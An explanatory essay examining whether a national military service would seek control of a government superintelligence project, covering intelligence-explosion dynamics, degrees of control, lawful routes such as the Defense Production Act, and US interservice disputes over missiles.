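# Would the Armed Forces Try to Take Control of a Government Superintelligence Project?

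## What would it mean for the military to take control of a superintelligence project?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. If a state tried to, its armed forces would have a stake in the result, and an army, navy or air force might try to take control of the project before the system became powerful enough to determine by itself who was in charge. How likely that is depends partly on how AI develops and partly on relations between soldiers and the civilians who give them orders. There is no such project to examine, so most of the evidence comes from related cases: the atomic bomb, coups, disputes between services over missions and money, and the way defence organisations treat the AI they already have.

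### What there would be to control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its present sense. His 2014 book of that name defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains" (quoted in Business Today, *What is ‘super intelligence’?*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be well above that, perhaps as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. A military service could try to take control of a project before it reached that level, while its best system was still AGI or something less capable.

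"Super intelligence" now has a second meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. Even a spam filter meets that definition. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October is therefore a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, not a new military branch like the Space Force or a project to build superintelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The one-word spelling, "superintelligence", keeps the older meaning, which some in Congress still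 use. The superintelligence ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September covers only one type of AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

Anyone who wanted to possess such a system would need the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and computing power, meaning the specialised chips in data centres that train and run the model. The weights are a file that fits on a few disk drives, and copying it leaves the original in place, so a thief might take the weights without the owner noticing. A data centre, by contrast, sits in a known place and draws a great deal of electricity, and soldiers can guard or surround it.

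Whoever has the weights and enough chips to run them has custody of the system, but not necessarily the legal right to decide what it does. A bank, for example, has custody of what is in its safe-deposit boxes but no right to spend it.

In this report, a government project is any state-directed effort to build superintelligence, whether in the state's own laboratories or through companies it directs. It would sometimes be hard to tell whether a company was part of such a project. A company with one classified contract is only a supplier, but one that needs an official's approval before each training run has in effect joined a government project, even if it is still privately owned.

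"The military" also needs narrowing. An armed service is a uniformed branch such as an army, navy or air force. It is a separate actor from the civilian leaders of the defence ministry and from the intelligence agencies, and the head of government has authority over them all. If a president handed the project to a civilian defence secretary, the army would gain nothing unless its own officers came to run, guard or shape the work, even though newspapers would report that the military had the project.

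### What "critical" means

The idea of a critical point in AI comes from nuclear physics. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and states the step Good left implicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Whether the process speeds up or dies out depends on how much each step adds, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight...*, explained by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor.

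Physicists under Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942, as a pile of graphite and uranium layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape the pile and some of which split other atoms. The average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another is called k. If k is below 1, each round of fissions is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, but at k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach this point between its 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place and the control rods far enough out, the neutron count kept climbing.

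Suppose an AI system's first improvement to itself counts as 1, and each later round of improvement yields k times the one before. The total gain S is then 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is below 1, multiplying S by k moves every term along one place, so S − kS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). The total gain is twice the first improvement when k = 0.5, ten times when k = 0.9, and a hundred times when k = 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit, because every round adds at least as much as the first. This is the critical point in the strict sense, when an AI system improves itself fast enough that progress no longer depends on human researchers.

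A very small difference in k separates the two regimes. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. If k had been 0.9994, about a tenth of one per cent lower, each stray neutron would have led to about 1,700 in all before the chain died out. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so it grew by a factor of about 16,000 in the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run.

The formula's biggest omission is time. At k = 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double, so a round in Fermi's pile must have lasted roughly a tenth of a second on average. If each round took a month instead, doubling would take 96 years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it plays a pivotal role in any intelligence explosion. In AI, it ranges from seconds for redesigning the software scaffold around a model, to months for designing a better training run, to decades for replacing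 the machines that print chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If they can't, growth may still be extremely fast, but it won't reach infinity at a fixed date, as it does in some models.

The value of k will also change over time. A uranium pile repeats the same reaction, but nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, as Yudkowsky conceded in the 2008 essay. At most, one could hope for an average k over many improvements. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open question. A shortage of training data, or the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, could also stop improvement well below perfect intelligence.

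The value of k also depends on how progress is measured. If a system's score doubles every round, its gains run 1, 2, 4, 8 and k is 2. But the logarithm of that score rises by the same amount each round, so measuring progress that way gives a k of 1. This problem arises with real scores. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the standard Elo rating, but exponentially when measured by the underlying odds of winning.

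The formula also assumes that the system gets a single push, whereas real developers keep pushing by hiring people, buying chips and having ideas. AI can therefore improve very quickly even with k well below 1, so fast progress does not prove that anyone has reached the critical point. How near that point is now remains disputed.

People also use "critical" more loosely to mean strategically decisive, so that whoever controls the system can coerce or overpower every rival. The nuclear comparison makes these two meanings look closer than they are. AI Impacts points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The leap in 1945 seems to have come from switching from chemical to nuclear reactions, so the threshold inside the bomb does not explain why it changed war. Similarly, an AI with a k of 0.9 could decide a war if its first gain were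 large enough, while an AI with a k just above 1 and year-long rounds might have no special military use for a long time.

Rendall and colleagues collect suggestions for how a superintelligent system could be militarily decisive. It might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, and either would neutralise a nuclear deterrent. They also report doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence were behind them, and others expect spies to wipe out any lead. But Rendall and colleagues observe that the fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were groundless. Similarly, officers who believe that a system will be decisive have a reason to want it, whether or not Fearon is right.

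### Five degrees of control

"Taking control" could mean anything from having a seat at meetings to staging a coup. Arguments about whether the military would do it often go wrong because the two sides have different degrees in mind. This section distinguishes five degrees of control.

| Degree of control | What the service has | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|
| A seat and information | Officers attend the governing board and see the test results | The project's head makes every decision and can ignore the officers' advice |
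| The power to set requirements | The service specifies what the system must do and turns down work that fails its tests | Others build the system and hold the weights |
| Custody of the system | The service holds the weights and the chips, in facilities that it runs | Civilians keep the legal right to decide how to use the system |
| Command of the whole project | An officer directs the staff, budget, research and security | The head of government can give that officer orders, or dismiss them |
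| Unlawful seizure | The service runs the system against the orders of the legitimate civilian authority | Nothing, for as long as the seizure holds |

An armed service can lawfully gain any of the first four forms of control through budgets, legislation, security rules or a decision by the head of government. All four are compatible with civilian control, the rule that elected or appointed civilians make the final decisions about military force. Seizure breaks that rule, though it may not give the service any new powers over the AI, since an officer who already commands the project can seize it by refusing an order.

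These degrees of control do not quite form a ranking from least to most. A service might have custody of the system but no say in what it is for, like a regiment that guards a mint. Over several years, the power to set requirements could shape a project more than custody would, because it determines what the engineers build. In a crisis, custody counts for more because a service that has it is already inside the data centre. A service with only a seat on the board would have to send troops into a data centre that somebody else runs, and then find people able to operate it.

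Custody also requires the ability to run the system, not just guard it. If troops surround a data centre but civilian engineers keep the passwords and encryption keys, the troops control only the building. A fair test is whether the service could run the system for a week without civilian help.

A seat on the board is the lowest degree of military control, and it counts only if the seat belongs to a military service. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined the board of the AI company OpenAI in 2024. His seat doesn't count, because he is retired and the army can't order him to vote one way or the other. People sometimes cite his appointment as military involvement, and it may well be a sign of government interest.

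### Where the question comes from

In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan quotes the passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that comes closest to starting the discussion. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, but would probably start if prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be close. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". Carrigan finds this politically naive, mainly because it assumes that technology firms are separate from the national security apparatus when they are already closely tied to it. He seems right about those ties, but they weaken Bostrom's prediction less, because a state that already works closely with a firm can take control of it more easily.

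Another part of the passage is more dated. Bostrom wrote that AI research would be hard to monitor because it requires only a personal computer, while projects that need a lot of physical capital would be easier to monitor. Leading AI work now depends on enormous data centres, so by his reasoning a state would find the front-runners fairly easily.

In 2024 the idea went from a prediction to a proposal, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and then a US congressional commission on China called for a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Seth Herd took up the theme in a forum post titled *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Herd considers formal nationalisation unlikely and unnecessary. He argues that politicians may be slow to see what AGI means, but people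 in national security will not be, and that a few armed officials at the company's door would be enough to tell it that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. In the table's terms, the government would have a seat backed by a threat, and perhaps the power to set requirements.

One commenter replied that the balance of power might have shifted towards the companies. The commenter argued that politicians need votes, the platforms influence what voters read, and a takeover would have to be prepared in secret over channels the companies own. Herd answered that this might be true of Google and Meta but not of OpenAI or Anthropic, which control no media, and that existing security law would probably be enough without a new bill. The first answer is reasonable. The second has little support, since Herd claims no legal expertise and relied on a chatbot for it.

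Neither Bostrom nor Herd says exactly who within the government would take control. Bostrom refers to intelligence agencies and political elites, and Herd to "the government", as if it were one actor. But someone has to send the armed officials, and someone has to run the project afterwards. An army, an intelligence agency and a defence minister may each have a view about who that should be.

In December 2026, companies still build the most advanced AI, and governments use it. For example, the US government's new information portal, America.gov, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The question is therefore whether the armed forces would try to take control if a government took over this work or started its own.

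## Who would run a government project, and how could a service gain control lawfully?

A service would need to take control of a project only if someone else had it. If a government gave the work to its army from the start, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, the army would already have custody and command, and could take more control only by disobeying orders. A literal Manhattan Project for AI would be under military command, though most people who call for one seem to have something else in mind.

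### The designs on offer

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a call. Its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing, so that suppliers filled the project's orders before any others. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* suggests that somebody inserted the passage into the commission's 800-page report, because the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in it. The recommendation does not settle who would run the project.

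Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed plan in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays from the same year. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI companies will more or less voluntarily join the big cloud-computing firms and the government in a single venture. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. The Defense Department might deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, but he does not settle which department would be in charge or whether a general or a civilian would lead. He admits that the arrangement is unusually private for such a powerful weapon. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

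*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI report that draws on conversations with officials from dozens of departments and agencies, concludes that if one department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has expertise in supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nuclear non-proliferation, and it can sustain larger projects than DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA, Cyber Command (the military's command for computer network operations), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA would support it. But most of the specialists interviewed for the report doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. The department would therefore supervise the project, including its security and chain of command, while private laboratories built the system.

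In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, analyse a "US National Project", though they favour an international halt to the most advanced AI work. In their scenario, the US government could nationalise AI companies, start its own laboratory or form a partnership with industry. They leave the project's leadership and legal path as open research questions, and also ask how a partnership might later turn into full nationalisation.

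None of these plans puts an intelligence agency in command, though Aschenbrenner wants the agencies to help with security, as do Harris and Harris. Such an agency would bring secrecy and vetted staff. In the United States, the president's choice of agency would matter a good deal, because the CIA is outside the Defense Department while the NSA is part of it. The NSA's director has traditionally been a serving general or admiral, so a project there could be led by a military officer without belonging to any service.

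| Design | Who commands | Who holds the weights | Where officers sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed service | A serving officer | The service | At every level |
| Energy ministry, as in Harris and Harris | Civilian officials supervise and companies run the daily work | Probably the companies, in secured data centres | In supporting bodies such as Cyber Command |
| Intelligence agency | The agency's director | The agency | At the top of the NSA, but not necessarily at the CIA |
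| Consortium, as in Aschenbrenner | Undecided | The joint venture, at a secure site | Undecided, with the Defense Department perhaps as customer |
| National project, as in Barnett and Scher | Undecided | The state, or companies working with it | Undecided |

The plans cover Chinese spies in much more detail than who would give the orders. If the law founding a project were equally vague about command, a service could argue that its own officers should give the orders.

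### Why there may be no project to take

The government may never start such a project. An atomic bomb has one use and one customer, whereas AI, like electricity or steel, is an input to thousands of products. A state can keep its military uses of AI secret without owning the rest of the industry. The United States protects the designs of its bombers and submarines, while private companies own much of the supply chain. A government would want exclusive control of superintelligence if it turned out to be a single system that could do anything on command. But if it had many suppliers and many uses, restricting it to the government would do a lot of economic damage for an uncertain military gain.

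AI also differs from the nuclear case in how much private money is involved. Barnett and Scher put the peak cost of the Manhattan Project, and of the Apollo moon programme, at about half a per cent of US GDP. Harris and Harris cite an expectation that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is about 1 per cent of GDP, roughly twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. No company was building atomic bombs for profit in 1942, but a government that took over AI today would have to compensate investors or, as Harris and Harris suggest, let them profit from some of what the project produced.

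A government can also get what it wants from a company without owning it, by offering large contracts, threatening to withdraw them and attaching security conditions. Aschenbrenner's own comparison with Boeing suggests this, since Boeing stayed private while supplying the military with bombers. He notes that Boeing built the B-29, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, and later used what it had learned from military aircraft to build civilian jets.

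So far, events have favoured the sceptics. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essays' forecasts in May 2026 and found most of the technical ones on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, its main law for directing industry, to set up a government project. The following month, a commission of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called for a new model of public and private partnership in *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026). Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028, so he may still be right. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his story of national danger is not a neutral description, and that telling it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Officials could likewise start a project because they thought one was inevitable, even if the case against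 it was good.

These objections are strongest against outright nationalisation and much weaker against a service gaining influence, because a service with a large enough contract can set requirements for a private company.

### Lawful routes to control

A service could gain control most quickly through a decision by the president. The president could move a project that exists only under an executive order by issuing another order, but would normally need a new law to move one that Congress has placed in the Energy Department by statute. Presidents also delegate individual powers. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 Trump delegated to the defence secretary a power to make agreements with industry, to speed up munitions production. If the president gave the defence secretary control of a project, the secretary would still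 have to decide to put a general or admiral in charge of it. That officer might lead a joint command rather than a service such as the army or navy. The services recruit, train and equip American forces, while joint commands such as Cyber Command, which draws its people from all the services, run operations.

Secrecy rules could give a service control more slowly. Whoever decides which facts are secret and who may see them can also decide which engineers work on the project and what its managers may tell outsiders. A service could gain much of this power if the project moved to a military site or used military clearances. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and to work in rooms built to keep secrets in. Harris and Harris propose using private firms for background checks because they think the government's clearance process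 is far too slow. This would also keep the vetting out of military hands.

A service could also work through Congress. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that the annual defence bill covers both the Defense Department and the Energy Department's national security programmes. A service that wanted a part in an Energy Department project could therefore appeal to the armed services committees, which know the service well. The committees could use the bill to put officers on the project's board or move its computers to a military site.

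Money is a narrower route to control for now. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act for the 2027 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is a tenth of what the cloud companies expected to spend in 2025, and the biggest items listed are chemicals, minerals and missiles. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that the department also cannot start new programmes under the stopgap budget, which runs to 11 December 2026, unless the budget law makes an exception.

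Control of chips might give the Pentagon more influence than control of money. Under the US-China Commission's plan, the defence secretary would decide which equipment got the top priority rating. A project could then belong to the Energy Department but still depend on the Pentagon for priority in getting chips.

Officers can also join a project individually. A civilian laboratory that is short of cyber specialists may borrow some from a service, which still decides their promotions. The admiral who heads the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department for an eight-year term. A similar post in an AI project would give one service a lasting place near the top. However, serving officers generally cannot hold civilian posts that need Senate confirmation unless Congress makes an exception. If the Senate confirmed a project's key officials, as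 Aschenbrenner suggests, that rule would keep serving officers out of those jobs by default.

War would give the president more options, though perhaps fewer than people assume. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize them without authority from Congress. Some older statutes let a president take over plants whose owners refuse to fill military orders. Their drafters had factories in mind, and it is unclear whether the statutes would cover a data centre, let alone a file of model weights.

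### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 because of the Korean War. The act gives its main powers to the president, who can delegate them. The clearest is the power to have the government's orders filled first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that a company selling access to an AI model would have to serve the government before its other customers, with the same product it sells them. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody seriously disputes it.

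Two further powers are less well established. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration metals such as copper between military and civilian factories, but presidents have barely used it since. Lawyers disagree about whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell, and by default the regulations let the company refuse.

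A lot therefore depends on what counts as a new product. If the government wants the same model without the company's contractual limits on its use, Rozenshtein thinks that both sides would have a case and that the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards looks much more like a demand for a new product, and it might also violate the company's right to free speech. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

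By the same reasoning, an order to hand over model weights would be hard to defend if the company sold only access through its own servers. Chips are an easier target. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the president might allocate so much computing power to the state that nobody else could train a leading model. The effect would be close to nationalisation, with no change of ownership. But the paper adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The president would also have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defence. Scarcity would probably be easier to argue for chips than for weights, because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

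The government may only need to threaten to use the Act. In February 2026 the defence secretary threatened the AI company Anthropic with it and, Lawfare reported, apparently dropped the idea within days. Rozenshtein observes that such a threat need not hold up in court if it is credible enough to change a company's behaviour.

Congress may yet change these powers. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would make it harder to compel a company, by limiting priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would also move many spending decisions from the president to other officials, according to the Congressional Research Service. For example, agencies would need the agreement of the manager of the Act's fund before guaranteeing a loan. The defence secretary currently manages the fund, so the bill would give the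 Pentagon more say in funding companies.

The power that Trump delegated in June fits Aschenbrenner's plan better than any other part of the Act. It lets the government and companies make "voluntary agreements" for national defence. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but this provision does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Although the June memo concerned munitions, a president might use the same kind of agreement to have AI companies pool their work, with the defence secretary convening them.

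### A project that asks for protection

Suppose the Energy Department runs a superintelligence project with company engineers and civilian guards, and finds that foreign hackers have copied some of its code. The director asks the military for help. The request would be reasonable, since ordinary guards are not much use against hackers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights.

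Cyber Command sends a small team to defend the network. To do so, the team needs a map of the network, a list of the most valuable files and notice of each training run. Its officers start attending the security meeting, and soon the management meeting too.

The team then writes security rules on whom the project may hire, which chips it can trust and when a new model may connect to outside networks. The officers can now set requirements, though so far only for security. If the director has promised not to start a training run at a site that fails inspection, they can also delay research.

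The project could move to an air force base if an inspection found that its laboratory was too close to a city. Harris and Harris recommend remote sites because spies find them harder to watch or infiltrate, and a base has land, fences and guards. The air force would not have custody as long as only Energy Department staff held the encryption keys. But if air force officers on loan to the project learned to run the system on the night shift, the service might soon pass the test of running it alone for a week.

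The biggest change comes when the service protecting the project also starts using its models. Harris and Harris argue that defenses alone cannot keep a superintelligence project safe, and that it must take part in offensive operations against foreign rivals from the start. New capabilities would go quickly into those operations, and cyber operators would make some urgent decisions themselves, within narrow limits. In the example, the officers' requirements would now extend to what the engineers build. Officers would ask for models that find weaknesses in foreign networks, and could argue that the project's own safety depended on getting them.

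After a second theft, the president wants one person to answer for the whole project. The general in charge of protecting it already has the site, the operators and the clearances. If no statute prevents it, the president can put the general in command just by signing an order.

Each officer in this example could be doing only what the director asked, without wanting control of the project. Civilians could also refuse at any stage. The Energy Department already uses contractors' armed guards at its nuclear weapons sites, and Harris and Harris suggest staffing the data centres with vetted contractors. The director could keep the keys in civilian hands, send borrowed officers home after a year, and ask a civilian agency for help with the network. But those conditions would take time to negotiate, and just after a theft the director would have little room to bargain.

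## Why would a service want control, and why might it hold back?

The general in that example gained control of the project almost by accident, whereas a service that wanted control would ask for it sooner and ask for more of it. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what armed services want, mostly using American evidence, and their theories imply different forecasts for a superintelligence project. American disputes over missiles, satellites, drones and computer networks provide a rough test of those forecasts.

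### What the theories predict

Most explanations of a government's actions treat it as one person pursuing a goal. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared this to watching chess on a screen and assuming that one player moves all the pieces. Several organisations might instead each move their own pieces by routine, or several players with different aims might bargain over every move. Allison built a model of government on each possibility.

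In the organisational model, leaders can choose only from what organisations already know how to do. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could order full mobilisation or none, because his army had no routine for partial mobilisation. The best forecast is therefore that an organisation will do tomorrow what it is doing today, with slight changes. Allison also listed eight things that the US Air Force tried to avoid, including intrusion by other services on its missions, obsolete equipment and a smaller share of the military budget. President Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money, but the service protested because its share fell. For example, if its budget had risen from $40 to $41.60 while the total rose from $100 to $110, its share would have fallen from 40 to about 38 per cent.

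On this model, a service would extend what it already does, such as defending networks and writing security rules, rather than suddenly bid for a whole superintelligence project. It would become much more active if the project reduced its share of the budget or was about to go to another service. In an emergency, the president would have to choose among organisations that already had guards, engineers with security clearances and data centres. Allison called these propositions tendencies and added that organisations change sharply after major crises. The model is therefore least reliable in the situation that matters most here, when news of an AI breakthrough has just caused alarm.

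The bureaucratic model concerns bargaining among officials, which can produce a result that none of them wanted. Both models help explain an episode from 1962. On 4 October, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the Soviet missiles took place ten days later, partly because the Defense Department and the CIA quarreled over who should fly. The Defense Department wanted a uniformed pilot in case the Soviets shot the plane down. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence operation and that it had modified its own U-2s to evade missiles better. The Air Force got the mission, but its pilots trained on the CIA's planes. A superintelligence project could end in a similar compromise, with a service operating a system that another agency had built and understood better.

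Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and the White House, paid more attention to how officers see their own service. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Brookings, 1974), he used "essence" to mean the dominant group's view of an organisation's proper work. For the Air Force of the 1950s, that work was flying bombers. Halperin argued that officials fight hard for work within this essence and care much less about the rest, though they may want a job outside it if a rival could use that job to encroach on their main work. He also argued that they value independence so highly that they will often accept a smaller budget in return for more control over how they spend it.

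Superintelligence does not clearly belong to the essence of any existing service. The officers who know most about computing rarely lead a service, and pilots, infantry officers and ship captains would not naturally see AI research as their job. But their job does include giving orders, so a system that planned whole campaigns would affect all of them. Halperin's theory therefore predicts little enthusiasm for the research and a strong reaction if a rival service got the resulting system. A service would also prefer its own system to a share in a common one. On a much smaller scale, the US Army and Air Force have each built their own chatbot.

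Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, compared two explanations of how France, Britain and Germany prepared for war between 1918 and 1939. According to organisation theory, officers value doctrine, an army's agreed principles about how to fight, because war is so uncertain. They resist inventions that would disrupt it, especially if war might come during the changeover, and they try to keep politicians out of their business. According to balance-of-power theory, civilians intervene when a foreign threat grows and force the armed forces to change. In the late 1930s, for instance, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to spend more on fighters when its leaders preferred bombers.

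A service that wants to avoid uncertainty might seek control of the project or hold back from it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish uncertainty about how to accomplish a task from uncertainty about the outsiders an organisation depends on. If a civilian laboratory held a superintelligent system, the service would have to depend on outsiders, and taking custody would end that dependence. But a system whose behaviour nobody could predict would make the task itself more uncertain. A cautious service might therefore want to hold the system and still be reluctant to use it. Under Posen's other theory, civilians frightened of a foreign rival might also push a service to take on the project when it had not asked for it.

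### Four motives

A service might want control of the project so that it can gain a new mission, keep that mission from another service, or avoid becoming obsolete. Its officers might also sincerely believe that the country would not survive unless the military ran the project. They would probably give this reason in public whatever their motive, so what they would accept instead of control is a more useful guide to their motive than what they say.

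An air force that wanted a new mission would insist on running the project and getting the budget and promotions that came with it. If it mainly wanted to keep the project from the navy, it could accept a civilian laboratory running it. If it feared obsolescence, a promise that AI would assist pilots without replacing them might be enough, and it might even be glad to see the project fail. Officers who sincerely believed in military control would reject both the civilian laboratory and the promise about pilots. Evidence that civilians could keep the system secure might persuade them, and they should prefer another service's bid to a civilian one. If they opposed both bids equally strongly, a belief in military control was probably not their main reason.

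These motives are usually mixed. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* explains foreign policy by officials' organisational, personal and political interests, and by their beliefs about what is right. After the Second World War, US Army commanders pictured a much deeper battlefield and concluded that they needed long-range missiles. An Air Force colonel, John Sutherland, thought the Army wanted missiles and atomic weapons to remain the mainstay of American forces. The commanders may well have believed what they said, even if Sutherland was right about why the idea appealed to them.

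### The case for expecting neglect

All four motives would lead a service to bid, but two books give reasons to expect it to hold back. In *The Masks of War* (1989), RAND analyst Carl Builder argued that each American service has a personality that outlasts its commanders and shapes which weapons it wants. He thought the Air Force loved aircraft more than any particular purpose for them. Edmund Beard's *Developing the ICBM* (1976) similarly argued that the United States could have had the intercontinental ballistic missile years earlier if the Air Force had been less attached to piloted bombers.

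If they are right, a service might ignore superintelligence as long as it could, because the invention would threaten the work its leaders had spent their careers on. The disputes below include the case Beard studied and five others.

| Dispute | Who bid | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, 1946–54 | The Air Force, against the Army and Navy | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 1950 | The Air Force got sole responsibility and made the intercontinental missile its top priority four years later |
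| Intermediate-range missiles, 1955–56 | The Army and the Air Force | Charles Wilson, defence secretary | The Air Force got all land-based missiles and the Navy got those on ships |
| Space rockets, 1958–60 | The Army, the Air Force and the civilian space agency NASA | Neil McElroy, defence secretary, and President Eisenhower | The Air Force got military launches and NASA got the Army's rocket team |
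| Spy satellites, 1958–65 | The Air Force and the CIA | Eisenhower, then the heads of the Defense Department and the CIA | A joint office under a civilian director |
| Larger drones, 2007 | The Air Force | Gordon England, deputy defence secretary | No single manager, and a joint task force |
| Computer networks, 2006–09 | The Air Force | Robert Gates, defence secretary | A joint command |

### Missiles

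The history of long-range missiles partly supports Beard. In 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the separate Air Force the next year, tried to get control of all missile development, according to an official Air Force history (Neufeld 1990). One of its offices had already written requirements covering the whole field to strengthen its claim. Henry Aurand, an Army general, objected that missiles were basically rockets and that an organisation concerned with pilots had a doubtful claim to them. The Army Air Forces' leaders agreed that flying came first, but thought their long-term future lay in missiles.

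Their spending did not reflect that belief. In 1947 they cancelled MX-774, their study of a long-range rocket. The contractor, Convair, continued the work with its own money, while the Air Force asked RAND to monitor the subject. The service still defended its claim to long-range missiles. During a review that began in December 1949, it accused the Army and Navy of illegally developing missiles with ranges above 500 miles, and in 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave it exclusive responsibility for long-range missiles. It was then paying for two winged missiles, Snark and Navaho, but had no project to build a long-range ballistic one. It signed a new study contract with Convair in January 1951, and the first phase cost $500,000.

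Technical doubt may explain this slow start and the small budget. The 1951 study called for a rocket that could carry an 8,000-pound warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target, which was extremely hard to do. The hydrogen bomb later made the problem easier, because a lighter warhead could destroy a city from a few miles away. Technical doubt does much less to explain why the Air Force tried to keep the Army and Navy out of the field, although it complained that their duplicate work wasted money.

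In 1952 the Air Force declared that missiles were just another type of aircraft. Sutherland, who defended the policy, thought that "push button war" was still many years away. General Earle Partridge, the head of the service's research command, thought it absurd to deny that a weapon able to carry hydrogen bombs over 5,000 miles was revolutionary. He warned that the "old fogies" would cling to aircraft. General Thomas White, then the deputy chief of staff for operations, tore up his reply and told Partridge he had some very cogent points. The policy stayed in place, and Neufeld suggests this may have been because White worried more about the Army and Navy.

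The push to build the missile came largely from a civilian, Trevor Gardner, a young businessman whom the Air Force secretary had hired as a special assistant. Gardner became convinced that Soviet progress had made the missile urgent, particularly after Moscow announced a hydrogen test in August 1953. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a faster programme. In May 1954 White gave the Atlas missile the highest development priority and moved it to a new office on the West Coast, away from the normal bureaucracy. He lectured his staff that ballistic missiles were here to stay. This fits Posen's account of civilians forcing change with the help of a few sympathetic officers, but the change came about seven years after the cancellation of MX-774.

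A service can therefore seek control of a technology and then neglect it. The Air Force wanted to keep anyone else from having long-range missiles but had little interest in buying them itself. If a service won a superintelligence project to keep it from others, it might underfund the research while still insisting that nobody else could do it.

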